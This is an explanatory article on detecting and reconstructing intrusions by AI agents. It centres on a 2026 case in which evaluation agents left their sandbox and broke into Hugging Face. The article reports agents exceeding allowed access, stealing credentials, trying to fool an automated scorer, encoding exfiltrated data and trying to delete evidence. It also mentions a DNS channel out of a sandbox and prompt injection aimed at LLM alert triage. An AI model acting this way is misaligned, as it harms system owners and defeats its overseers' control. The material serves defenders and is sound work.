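# Detecting and reconstructing intrusions by AI agents: logs, anomaly detection, forensic records and the position of small organisations

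## What is an intrusion by an AI agent, and what records does it leave?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and chooses its own next steps. A person sets a task. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command, sometimes for hours. An intrusion is access to a computer system without its owner's permission, whatever the intruder's purpose. An agent that enters a system without permission to look for the answers to its own test has intruded, just as a gang that breaks in to copy customer records has.

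In 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations, in several cases while an AI laboratory was testing the agents. Defenders mostly have to do the same work as in earlier intrusions, which is to notice the intruder, reconstruct what it did, and establish who or what it was. But an agent can try thousands of commands over a weekend, and there may be no person who intended the break-in. Defenders therefore rely heavily on logs, the time-stamped records of events that computer systems keep as they run.

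### Three situations

A criminal or a state can direct the agent. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 targets. The wiki entry *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* discusses that campaign alongside one in which a single operator used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. The Mexican case came to light because the firm Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials. These intrusions can also be quick. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes one that researchers at the security company Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026. The attacker got in through a flaw in a public notebook, a web page for running code. An agent then took cloud credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove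 the right to use a system) and had copied a database in under an hour.

An agent can also leave the bounds of a developer's test and break into a system without anyone having wanted it to. An evaluation is a test in which a developer or an outside tester measures what a model can do or tends to do. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is an evaluation of hacking skill built from 898 real software flaws. For each flaw, the agent receives an input that triggers it and has to turn that input into a working attack on a practice target. The agent proves success by fetching a secret string, the "flag", that it could not reach without breaking in. The strongest model in the comparison solved 157 tasks within the two-hour limit.

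Developers run such tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Sandboxes are seldom completely sealed, because an agent that writes software usually has to fetch software packages from outside. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes a small gap in one sandbox. Earlier in 2026, the security firm Check Point showed that ChatGPT's code sandbox blocked web traffic but allowed DNS queries, the lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address, and that these queries could be used as a hidden two-way channel. OpenAI fixed the gap in February, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

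Finally, an agent in ordinary use can exceed its permissions. Suppose that a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a broken build, and the assistant finds a colleague's password in a settings file and uses it to log in to a database. The task and most of the access were legitimate, so the intrusion is harder to separate from authorised activity than in a criminal attack. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes one safeguard in Codex, its coding agent. A second model can review any tool call that requires elevated permissions before the call runs, and then either block it or ask the user. Logging in with a password found in a file may not require elevated permissions, so this check probably covers only part of the problem.

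For an investigator, the three situations differ mainly in where the record of the agent's activity is kept. A criminal who rents a model from a commercial provider may leave a record with that provider. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so a criminal who uses one on their own machines leaves a record only there. In a developer's test, the developer has the full record. When an employee's assistant oversteps inside a company, the company may well hold both the agent's record and the logs of the system it entered.

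### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case is an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. In July 2026 OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had reduced their usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most they could do. Agents found a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied their sandboxes with software packages, used it to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers activity from 9 to 13 July, including the agents' preparations on a third party's machine. According to OpenAI, they were inside Hugging Face's production systems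 from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its evaluation on 20 July and announced the next day that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026).

### Which stage leaves which record

Five kinds of log matter here. An application log records requests, uploads and errors in the program that customers use, such as an upload service. A host log records the processes started on the underlying machine and, if the owner has configured it to, the files they opened. An identity log records logins, newly issued tokens and permission changes. A cloud control log records requests to the systems that manage rented or pooled computers, such as a request to start a machine or read a stored secret. Hugging Face managed its machines with Kubernetes,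 a common system for running programs on groups of computers, which can keep an audit log of this kind. A network log records which machine contacted which address, when, and how many bytes passed, but usually not the content.

A typical intrusion runs through five stages. The examples are from Hugging Face, with the times that OpenAI gives.

| Stage | Example, July 2026 (UTC) | Record | Who holds it |
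|---|---|---|---|
| First access | 11 July, 04:38: a crafted dataset makes a worker machine return its own settings | Application log: the upload, the account behind it, the request | Operator of the attacked service |
| Running code | 11 July, 16:07: first command on a worker machine | Host log: a process that the program does not normally start | Whoever runs the machine |
| Taking credentials | 11 July, 20:18: agents extract a key to the company's private network | Host log: files and settings read. Cloud control log: stored secrets read | Operator; cloud provider for its own control log |
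| Moving to other machines | 12 July, 22:59: agents enrol an outside machine in the private network | Identity log: a credential in use from a new place. Cloud control log: new machines or containers | Operator; identity, network or cloud provider |
| Copying data out | 13 July, 00:50: agents download source code through the private network | Network log: destination, time, volume. Application log of the receiving service | Operator; network provider; the outside service |

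The theft of a key and its later use appear in different logs, often at different organisations. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, therefore recommends that defenders pair host records of credential collection with the Kubernetes and cloud logs where the stolen credential would next appear. A company that keeps only host logs might see that a program read a key but never learn what the key was used to access.

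A victim seldom holds all the records in the right-hand column. During the July intrusion, the agents worked largely from a machine that belonged to neither company, a test application that a customer of the cloud firm Modal had left reachable without a login. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine while it was fighting the intrusion. In the passage that Schneier quotes, it says it based its reconstruction on those logs.

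The agents also left traces on public websites. In Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, outside researchers report that the agents created almost a million links on a link-shortening site, each holding a fragment of code and the address of the next link. Anyone could have read these links for more than two months. The researchers decoded over 80,000 pieces of attack code from them, and Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found itself. Hugging Face already knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it did not know about this list of links.

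### Reading a short log

The following five lines are invented, on the pattern of the July intrusion. "Cluster" marks lines from the cloud control log.

```
02:14:07  application  worker-07    opened dataset "samples-v2", settings point to a local file
02:14:09  host         worker-07    python started sh              user=svc-convert
02:14:31  cluster      svc-convert  read secret "storage-key"      allowed
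02:14:40  cluster      svc-convert  create privileged container    denied
02:15:02  network      worker-07    48 KB out to a public text-sharing site, encrypted
```

These lines show that a machine that converts datasets opened one that directed it to a file on the machine's own disk. Two seconds later it started a command shell (`sh`), which a converter has little reason to do. An account called svc-convert read a stored key, then tried and failed to create a container with wide powers over its host machine. Within a minute of the first line, the machine had sent a small amount of data to an outside site.

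These log lines do not identify the intruder. The account svc-convert is the converter's own, and Elastic warns that an intruder's commands may then look like the activity of a legitimate service account. A log line names the credential, whoever is using it. The pace suggests automation, but a simple script is as fast as an agent, and a practised person with prepared commands is not much slower.

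The lines also don't show whether the 48 kilobytes were the key or a harmless error message. Keeping a full copy of the traffic might not help, because the data in it could be encoded. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that analysts found in them after reproducing the key the agents had used to encode their data.

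The five lines also may not all come from the intrusion. Only the machine, the account and the time connect them, and if the converter was processing another customer's dataset at that moment, one of the lines could be unrelated.

The "denied" on the fourth line shows that logs also record failed actions, so a large total may include many failures. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, and the company said that most of them failed (Fortune, 2026). By noze's daily figures, about 4,900 took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had got anything out of Hugging Face's production machines. The total is a fair measure of how much the investigators had to read, but it is nearly useless as a measure of damage.

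Missing log entries are even harder to interpret. According to noze, Hugging Face's network logs ruled out bulk copying from the database behind its dataset service. That does not rule out a smaller theft, since a stolen key can be a few dozen characters long. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, makes the general point that finding no bulk extraction in the logs reviewed does not mean that no data left. An event can also be missing because nobody had switched on the log that would have recorded it.

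### The victim's logs and the developer's transcripts

OpenAI held a different kind of record, the transcript. A transcript is the developer's record of an agent's run, including its messages, its tool calls and their results. It often includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Hugging Face's host log might show that a process started, while the transcript would show the command that started it, the output, and a paragraph or two on why the agent tried it.

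*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) shows how much this adds. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could count about 1,200 agents that had joined an improvised message board, roughly 700 of which took part in the attack. Hugging Face could tell from its own side that it faced a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, but its technical timeline uses the singular "the agent" throughout.

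The two records also led to different accounts of the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and the datasets they opened fit that explanation well. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, and to care less about the answer keys. The transcripts are better evidence here because an access log would look much the same under either motive, though an agent's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to why it acted.

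In other respects the victim's records are better. A transcript holds only what the agent sent and what came back. It cannot show whether a stolen key still works, whose data was in a table the agent viewed briefly, or whether a planted change is still in the source code. Hugging Face had to establish such things on its own systems. For example, it checked that its published software packages still matched their expected digital fingerprints, as noze describes. OpenAI could not have done this from its transcripts.

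The evidence was split between Hugging Face and OpenAI, and for several days neither company knew that the other held part of it. On 16 July Hugging Face wrote that it could not tell which model was behind the attack. It considered a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an open-weight model without any. The transcripts that would have identified the model were on OpenAI's servers. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.

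Access to transcripts depends on whoever holds them. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues access for six days, shared more data when they asked, and kept the right to redact non-public information from what they published. They state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. When a criminal runs an open-weight model at home, the victim has no developer to ask for transcripts and may only ever have its own logs, unless someone recovers the attacker's files, as Gambit Security did in the Mexican case.

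## How do security teams notice an agent's intrusion?

Security teams look for intrusions in telemetry, the logs and measurements they collect from their systems. Almost all of it records ordinary work. They search it using fixed rules, anomaly detection, correlation of weak signals and, more recently, language models that sort the alerts. Large teams tend to combine all four methods, since each misses intrusions that another may catch.

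### Four ways to search telemetry

A fixed rule describes in advance an event that should raise an alert, and software checks each new log line against it. A rule might be "alert when a program that converts datasets starts a command shell". Rules are cheap, easy to explain and useful from the first day, because they need no record of past activity. But they miss whatever their author did not anticipate. Hugging Face's dataset loader, for example, had a list of permitted web addresses, and it rejected the agents' early attempts to make it fetch cloud credentials from an address not on the list. According to Elastic, the agents then made the loader read files on its own disk, which the list did not cover.

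Rules that look for an indicator of compromise, a trace such as an address, file or account name that points to a known intrusion, go out of date fastest. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, an analysis for the security firm SecureLayer7, Hatagale reports that the agents exchanged commands and results through more than 100 single-use addresses on a public service. By the time a defender blocked one of these addresses, the agents would probably have finished with it. Blocking sites with poor reputations would not have helped much either, because the agents also used text-sharing sites and public datasets, and noze points out that such sites have excellent reputations.

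Anomaly detection flags activity that departs from a learned or stated description of normal activity. To build a simple version, a team picks a quantity, such as the number of stored secrets an account reads in an hour, and collects several weeks of history. If the account averages four reads an hour with a standard deviation of two, an hour with 30 reads is 13 standard deviations above the average, and the software raises an alert. An even simpler version flags anything that happens for the first time. Elastic has a rule that flags the first time an account is used to look up its own identity in Amazon's cloud service, which intruders often do to test a stolen key.

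An intruder who reads one secret an hour stays within the normal range and escapes this kind of detector, while a harmless software release may set it off on hundreds of machines. Machines that exist for only a few minutes have no history of their own, so the team has to define what is normal for a role, such as "dataset converter", and compare each new machine with that. If an intruder was already active while the team was collecting the history, the detector will treat the intrusion as normal.

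Correlation combines weak signals that share an account, machine or time into a stronger one. For example, the software might give 30 points when a converter starts a shell, 25 when it reads a stored key and 25 when it sends data to a text-sharing site. None of these alone reaches the alarm threshold of 70, but if all three happen on one machine within five minutes, the total is 80 and the software raises an alarm.

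The method depends on grouping requests by the right attribute. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026), Sysdig's own account of the May 2026 intrusion through a public notebook, reports that the attacker sent 12 requests to a cloud service through 11 different network addresses in 22 seconds. Software that groups requests by address would have counted only one or two from each, so grouping them by access key would have had a much better chance of exposing the attack. Elastic lists a rule for a cloud token in use from several addresses.

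Records from different programs are harder to join because they may not share any field. *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* (knightmare, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese forum for IT staff, describes a hypothetical engineer whose four monitoring systems each show one minor oddity. The post recommends giving each task an identifier that every program copies into its logs, a method that open-source tools already support. This works well for a company's own agents and services. An intruder's commands may not carry the identifier, although its absence could be a clue.

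Triage means sorting alerts by how likely they are to be real and how serious they would be, to decide which ones a person should review. When a language model does this, software first gathers an alert's context, such as who owns the account, what ran just before and which other alerts came from the same machine. The software puts the alert and its context into a prompt and asks the model for a rating and a reason. Alerts with a high rating go to a person.

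Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, does something similar with proposed changes to its source code. sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026) describes a pipeline in which software selects the events that matter for security from about 10,000 proposed changes a week and adds context. A model then labels each change benign or malicious and gives its reasons, and staff review those labelled malicious. Datadog caught an AI agent's malicious contributions this way, although one of them ran code before other safeguards limited its effect. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless change in a hundred, staff would have about 100 false alerts to read each week, which a few people could manage.

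If a model rates a real attack as unimportant, probably nobody looks at it again, whereas its false alarms reach someone who can correct them. The model also reads text that the intruder may have written, such as file names, comments and error messages, which can contain instructions meant for the model. One of the attacks on Datadog targeted a triage workflow that ran on a language model.

### Why most alerts are false

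Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when intrusions are rare. Suppose a company's machines run for a total of 50,000 hours a day, and an intruder is active during 20 of those hours. A detector catches 80% of the compromised hours and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. It produces 0.8 × 20 = 16 true alerts and 0.02 × 49,980 ≈ 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 64 is real.

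Elastic advertises that its own security team cut triage time from 30 minutes to under three. At 30 minutes each, checking these 1,016 alerts would take 508 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 64 people. At three minutes each, it would take about 51 hours. This time saving is the main reason to automate triage, but it is only worthwhile if the faster judgements are about as accurate.

The company could instead use three detectors and alert only when all three flag the same hour. If the detectors are independent, so that an error by one doesn't make an error by another more likely, their probabilities multiply. All three flag a compromised hour with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and a clean hour with probability 0.02³ = 0.000008, which gives about 10 true alerts and 0.4 false ones a day. The company could also alert when at least two detectors flag the same hour. If each flags it with probability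 p, the probability of an alert is 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

| When the company alerts | True alerts (of 20 compromised hours) | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One detector fires | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| At least two of three independent detectors fire | 18 | 59 | 23% |
| All three independent detectors fire | 10 | 0.4 | 96% |
| All three fire, but they share a cause of false alarms | 10 | 50 | 17% |

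Real detectors are not independent. A nightly backup reads many files, uses a powerful account and sends a lot of data across the network, so it could easily set off separate detectors for all three. In the last row of the table, events of this kind set off all three detectors in one of every 1,000 clean machine-hours. This adds 50 false alerts a day, over a hundred times the number calculated for independent detectors. If the three detectors always fired together, they would be no better than one, and the company would again get 16 true alerts and 1,000 false ones.

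Missing half of the compromised hours may be acceptable, because the 20 hours probably belong to one or two intrusions and the company only has to notice each intrusion once. If each hour carried an independent 51% chance of detection, the odds of missing all 20 would be less than one in a million. But an intruder who escapes a detector in one hour will often escape it in the next for the same reason. If all three detectors rely on host logs and the intruder is on a machine without them, the company could miss every hour.

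A planted credential avoids much of this problem. The team leaves a fake password or key where an intruder would look, and gets an alert if anyone uses it. No legitimate program needs it, so false alarms should be very rare. In its post-mortem of the Hugging Face intrusion, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends planting many of these. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, says in a piece for SANS, which trains security staff, that agents cannot easily tell real credentials or systems from fake ones. But a fake key raises no alarm if the intruder finds a real one first and has no reason to keep looking.

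### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion by combining several of these methods. According to its statement of 16 July, a language model in its anomaly-detection pipeline separated real signals in the security telemetry from the daily noise, and correlating those signals then flagged the compromise. Single events would probably not have been enough, since Lee writes that the early probes each fell below the threshold at which the team would escalate an alert. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes a passage from Hugging Face's later timeline, in which the company describes having to correlate thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agents kept trying new paths.

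Accounts of that timeline disagree about what went wrong next. noze writes that several security tools produced signals but nothing correlated them during the attack. Hatagale writes that the tools did combine the signals into a coherent picture, but did not raise the alert's severity or send an urgent call to the team on duty. knightmare also describes signals that the tools had partly correlated but that never reached the engineer on duty. Hatagale's version better fits Hugging Face's own statement that correlation flagged the compromise. Most likely the system detected the attack but rated its severity too low to trigger an urgent call.

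Neither Hugging Face's statement of 16 July nor the accounts by noze and Hatagale give the time of the first alert or the first human response, but other known times limit how long the intrusion could have gone unnoticed. By OpenAI's account, the first access came at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last action that noze lists came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The dwell time, from an intruder's first access to its discovery, was therefore at most about 57½ hours. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that is literally true, people discovered it on the Monday, at least 43 hours after the first access.

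The weekend very probably caused some of the delay. Hugging Face states that the intruder moved through its clusters, the groups of machines it manages together, over a weekend. It also says that, as one of its repairs, a severe alert now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A company has little reason to announce that repair if its old arrangement had worked. Hatagale also concludes that the missing page delayed the response. The low severity rating could have caused a delay on a weekday too, but an employee at work might then have come across the alert within an hour or two. How many hours the weekend added depends on when the first correlated alert appeared.

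According to noze, the agents had full control of one machine by 19:53 UTC that Saturday and connected it to the company's private network at 21:23. At 22:43, a single stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several clusters. Someone paged at 19:53 would have had almost three hours to prevent that last step. It might still have been difficult, because the agents were also building containers across eleven machines that restarted when deleted. A response by midnight would at least have come before the agents reached the company's source code system on Sunday and copied files from it on Monday. About 5,000 of the 17,600 recovered actions were on those two days.

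The Cloud Security Alliance gives a different account of the attack's rhythm. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which republishes a news report on the post-mortem, describes two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and a final day of intense activity. Hugging Face's own replay of the intrusion shows a peak on the day it labels the third of five, and noze's figures place 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total, on that Saturday. The replay is probably the better guide because it is based on recovered logs. It also makes the weekend more important, since few people were likely to be at work on the busiest day.

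Hatagale argues that the fault was only in escalation, not in detection. This distinction helps the engineers who have to repair the system, since they need to change how it rates and routes alerts and may not need new sensors. But on Saturday night the agents were as free to act as if no tool had detected them.

### Would ordinary rules have caught it?

Elastic compared public descriptions of the attack with its existing detection rules and found rules for several stages. Elastic sells these tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the rules specify events that a reader can compare with what the agents did. The table lists some of those events, the matching Elastic rules, and ordinary work that could trigger the same rules.

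| What the agents did | Existing rule | Ordinary work that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands from the dataset converter | Suspicious Child Execution via Web Server | A converter that calls a helper program |
| Read many stored secrets | Kubernetes Rapid Secret GET Activity Against Multiple Objects | A deployment tool that starts a new service |
| Started a container with wide powers over its machine | Kubernetes Privileged Pod Created | A storage or monitoring tool that needs those powers |
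| Joined the private network from a worker machine | Potential Tunneling via Tailscaled | An engineer who connects a new machine |
| Exchanged data through public file services | DNS Request to Suspicious File Upload/Download Service | A user's script that downloads a sample file |

The right-hand column shows why a company cannot switch on every rule and page someone for each match. Vectra AI's *What the Hugging Face Incident Teaches Us About Behavioral Detection* makes the same point about this attack. A new device on the private network or a new container with broad privileges can be legitimate, so the team needs to know who added it, whether that is normal for them, and what happened before and after. Vectra AI also sells detection tools.

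The rule in the table's first row, which looks for unexpected programs, would have missed the first access. That access made the converter read a file and return its contents, and Hatagale stresses that none of the agents' code ran at that point. The rule would have had nothing to match until the agents ran their first command at 16:07 UTC, about eleven and a half hours later. To catch the attack earlier, the company would have needed a check on the dataset's settings, such as an alert whenever they point to a file on the converter's own disk.

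Elastic recommends focusing alerts on outcomes that an intruder can hardly avoid, such as a converter that starts a shell, a program that collects credentials, a credential used from a new place, or a new program that contacts an unusual address. It advises keeping these alerts on even when the program responsible is an approved AI agent. Clark comes to a similar conclusion from the May intrusion. Attackers who reuse a script leave the same sequence of commands at each victim. An agent may write a different sequence each time, but it still has to read a credential or copy a database.

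Elastic replayed the intrusion through its own language-model triage product, using public reports and mock data, and the product assembled the events into an attack chain. Elastic doesn't claim complete coverage, and the demonstration didn't test accuracy, because the engineers already knew that the data contained an attack. An accuracy test would also need a realistic amount of harmless activity, and would have to count the attacks the model dismissed and the harmless alerts it passed on. In its statement, Hugging Face describes a success on real telemetry but doesn't give either number.

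Hatagale proposes a test of this kind, in which a team would replay the agents' recorded actions in a copy of its own systems and note which action first sets off each detector, such as the 4,000th or the 11,000th. The team would then run an ordinary conversion job to see whether it sets off the same detectors. This would show how far an intruder gets before an alert, which is more informative than a list of rules. But the replay that Hugging Face published shows only representative commands, with hostnames and other details removed or made generic. The team would have to fill in much of the attack, and the result would depend on how well it did so.

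### Are agents easy to spot?

Many of the agents' actions looked strange once people examined them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists parallel work, repeated actions, invented material in the logs and routes that a person would not choose as signs of an AI-driven attack. According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, such signs convinced Hugging Face's staff that the intruders were agents, not a person. The agents repeated steps that had already worked, probably because parallel copies did not know what the others had done. They followed skilled attacks with malformed or pointless commands, left encryption keys behind and filled activity logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text. Elastic adds that searches and other traces contained the names of benchmarks, which revealed what the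 agents were looking for.

Some of these habits should make an intruder easier to notice. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, and a service account that has never had a request denied and then has 50 denied in an hour is a good candidate for an alert. Elastic lists several rules for denied requests. Parallel work can also produce activity that is rare in normal use, such as the same key being used from several places within seconds.

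The 17,600 actions were probably less conspicuous than they sound. On the busiest day there were about five a minute, spread over many machines, on a platform that processes datasets for the public all day. A detector could not have seen the total at the time, because it comes from logs that Hugging Face retrieved from the agents' outside machine. The failed attempts also make the few successful actions harder for the defender to find. Hatagale counts 56 actions that copied data out, about 0.3% of the total.

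The agents used old techniques. Akamai, which sells network and security services, divides the attack into seven steps and observes that none would have surprised a reader of a 2015 penetration test report. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Akamai sees this familiarity as a problem because defenders tend to look for something exotic. But it also helps defenders, since detection rules for familiar techniques already exist. The agents were harder to detect where they used ordinary services for ordinary-looking purposes, such as reading from a public dataset.

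The agents also did little that would have made a customer complain. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, one of the timeline's authors, who noticed that the agents had made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the action. Those requests removed no machines and broke no services. Companies sometimes discover an intruder because something stops working, which was unlikely here. A burst of simulated deletions from a dataset converter would be strange in a cloud log, but someone would have to be looking for it.

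The behavioural signs are therefore more useful for identifying the kind of intruder than for detecting an intrusion. Elastic recommends using them as context alongside other alerts and advises against blocking activity because of them alone. Ordinary software also repeats requests that have already succeeded, and people mistype commands. Invented material can also mislead investigators. Red Sky Alliance reports that Hugging Face's staff struggled to tell leftover benchmark code from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

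Other agents may not share these habits. The repeated steps seem to have come from poor coordination between copies of an agent, and a developer could remove much of the repetition by giving the copies a shared list of completed steps. The benchmark names came from the test the agents were taking, and a criminal's agent would have no reason to search for a benchmark. Defenders who tuned their detectors to these signs would be relying on mistakes that are fairly easy to correct.

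### Two intrusions that people directed

Other parties can also notice an agent, depending on what they can see. Anthropic, as the provider of Claude Code, noticed the state-linked campaign it disclosed in November 2025. If one customer's agent scans 30 organisations, each organisation sees a small part of the activity in its own logs and may well dismiss it, while the provider can see all 30 scans in the requests from that customer's accounts. The provider can also read the instructions and the model's replies, so it may not have to infer the agent's purpose from network traffic.

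A provider's detection has other weaknesses. Security companies send models instructions that look much like an attacker's, and an attacker can claim to be a security company. The provider may also be unable to tell whether a command worked on the victim's system or whether the victim had given permission. It sees nothing if the attacker uses an open-weight model. Even a clear alert helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June about agents in its own tests, and the staff on call let the evaluation run.

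In the May 2026 case, the evidence came from the attacked systems. Sysdig's researchers recorded the attacker's first connection, through the notebook program marimo, at 18:23:44 UTC on 10 May. Within half a minute the attacker was searching the machine for credentials. At 19:26:31 the attacker used one of them on Amazon's cloud service, and soon afterwards fetched a key for logging in to another server. Eight short login sessions on that server began at 19:30:30, and by 19:32:23 the attacker was copying the contents of an internal database. These times span about 69 minutes, though Clark describes the whole attack as taking under an hour. About an hour of that passed between the search for credentials and their first use, so the active part was much shorter.

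Since speed alone cannot distinguish an agent from a script, Clark looked for evidence that something had composed the commands during the attack, and gives four signs:

- The attacker copied particular tables from a database whose application nothing on the server identified. One table did not belong to the application that the list otherwise resembled.
- A comment in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", appeared among the commands.
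- The commands suited a program that would read the results. They put separators between outputs, limited the number of lines and discarded error messages.
- Values from one command's output, such as a password, turned up in later commands.

The first sign is weaker than Clark suggests. The attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before copying one of them, and could have read the name in the reply instead of guessing it. Something would still have chosen the next command after seeing the previous result, as an agent does. Clark acknowledges that people also write scripts with some of the features in the third sign, and that a script with enough logic could pass values from one command to the next.

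Clark also argues that a person could not have left the comment while working from six addresses at a sub-second pace. But eight sessions in 113 seconds is about one every 14 seconds, which a person could manage by pasting prepared commands, and a proxy service could have supplied the addresses. Together, the signs make an agent the most likely explanation, though they do not rule out a person pasting in each step from a language model.

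It is hard to say whether an ordinary company would have noticed this attack. Clark does not say whose systems they were, and Sysdig, which sells detection tools, had the full text of the commands. A company with only login records would have seen one key used from six addresses in two minutes, which is suspicious enough to investigate. By the time anyone read that alert, the attacker would probably have finished copying the database.

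## How do investigators reconstruct thousands of automated actions?

Once a security team has noticed an intruder, it needs to know which machines the intruder controlled, which credentials it took and whose data it copied. Investigators reconstruct the sequence and effects of the intrusion from the records it left. One analyst could read a few hundred commands typed by a human intruder, but Hugging Face had to examine about 17,600 actions, many of them encoded. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's view that doing this by hand was impractical, and that thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked.

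### From raw logs to a sequence of events

Investigators begin by preserving the records, because the response to an intrusion tends to destroy them. A container that restarts usually loses its local logs, and wiping a machine to remove an intruder also erases the traces. Investigators copy logs and disks to a place the intruder cannot reach before anyone rebuilds the affected systems. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over Artifactory, the service that supplied software packages to its test environment. OpenAI took the service offline but kept its storage.

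Material on public websites can disappear at any time. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, describes two public repositories that the agents used to pass files. The company listed 547 objects in them during the intrusion and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and copied files. According to Swarm traces, the agents also tried to delete evidence of their attacks.

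Investigators then convert all the timestamps to a single clock. Computer clocks drift, some programs log local time, and some logs show when a record reached a central server, which may be minutes after the event. To correct for this, an investigator finds an event that two systems both recorded, such as an upload, and uses the difference between the two times as the offset. But some gaps are real delays. According to OpenAI, a control script on Hugging Face's machines checked for new commands every five seconds, so a command could start several seconds after an agent posted it.

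Many of the commands also need decoding. The agents cut some of their data into chunks, compressed it and scrambled it with a key, using an operation called XOR. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For example, the letter K is 01001011 in binary. The key 00101010 turns it into 01100001, the letter a, and applying the key again turns the a back into K. Searching a scrambled log for a password will not find it, but anyone with the key can easily undo the scrambling.

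Hatagale writes that the agents had leaked the key in their own logs, and that most of the secrets Hugging Face recovered with it were access tokens. According to noze, the agents' messages also carried sequence numbers and checksums. A checksum is a short number calculated from a message's content, so an analyst who has reassembled the chunks can recalculate it to see whether any are missing or damaged. Hugging Face decoded most of the material, but not all. Swarm traces, written by outside researchers, reports hundreds of encoding formats in the links they collected. Some encrypted pieces could be opened only with keys from other chains of links.

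Automated intruders repeat themselves, so an analyst next replaces the parts of each command that vary, such as file names and random identifiers, with placeholders and groups the commands that then look alike. Forty attempts to read forty different secrets become one group with a count of 40. If 39 of them failed and one succeeded, however, a label such as "failed attempts to read secrets" would hide the successful attempt. The analyst therefore has to keep a record of each action's outcome or split the group by outcome.

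### Joining two logs

Investigators then link records from different systems through whatever details the records share. In the invented example below, the first log comes from a machine the intruder used, and the second from the victim's platform.

```
Intruder's machine (its own clock)
09:14:05  upload dataset "probe-31"   token ...7c2e   ok
09:14:21  upload dataset "probe-32"   token ...7c2e   ok
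09:15:02  note: "storage key works"
```

Victim's platform (UTC)
09:12:18  upload "probe-31"             token ...7c2e   accepted
09:12:26  worker-12 opened "probe-31"   2 KB of settings returned
09:12:34  upload "probe-32"             token ...7c2e   accepted
09:12:41  worker-12 opened "probe-32"   error, path rejected
```

Both logs contain the two uploads, with the same dataset names and token. The times differ by 107 seconds for each upload, so the intruder's clock is probably ahead by that amount. The dataset names then connect each upload with what the worker machine did a few seconds later. Both uploads look successful in the upper log, but the lower log shows that only "probe-31" returned anything.

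Matching by time alone would be much less reliable. At the pace of the busiest day in July, an investigator who accepted any match within 30 seconds on either side would have about five candidates for every line in the platform's log. Also requiring a shared credential, file name or machine reduces the number of candidates, often to one.

The note in the upper log is only an agent's statement that a key works. The agent wrote it at 09:13:15, allowing for the offset, so the investigator would look for that key in the storage service's log at about that time. If the service logs every use of a key and there is no entry, the agent was probably mistaken. If the service keeps no such log, nobody can tell whether the key worked, and the victim should replace the key anyway.

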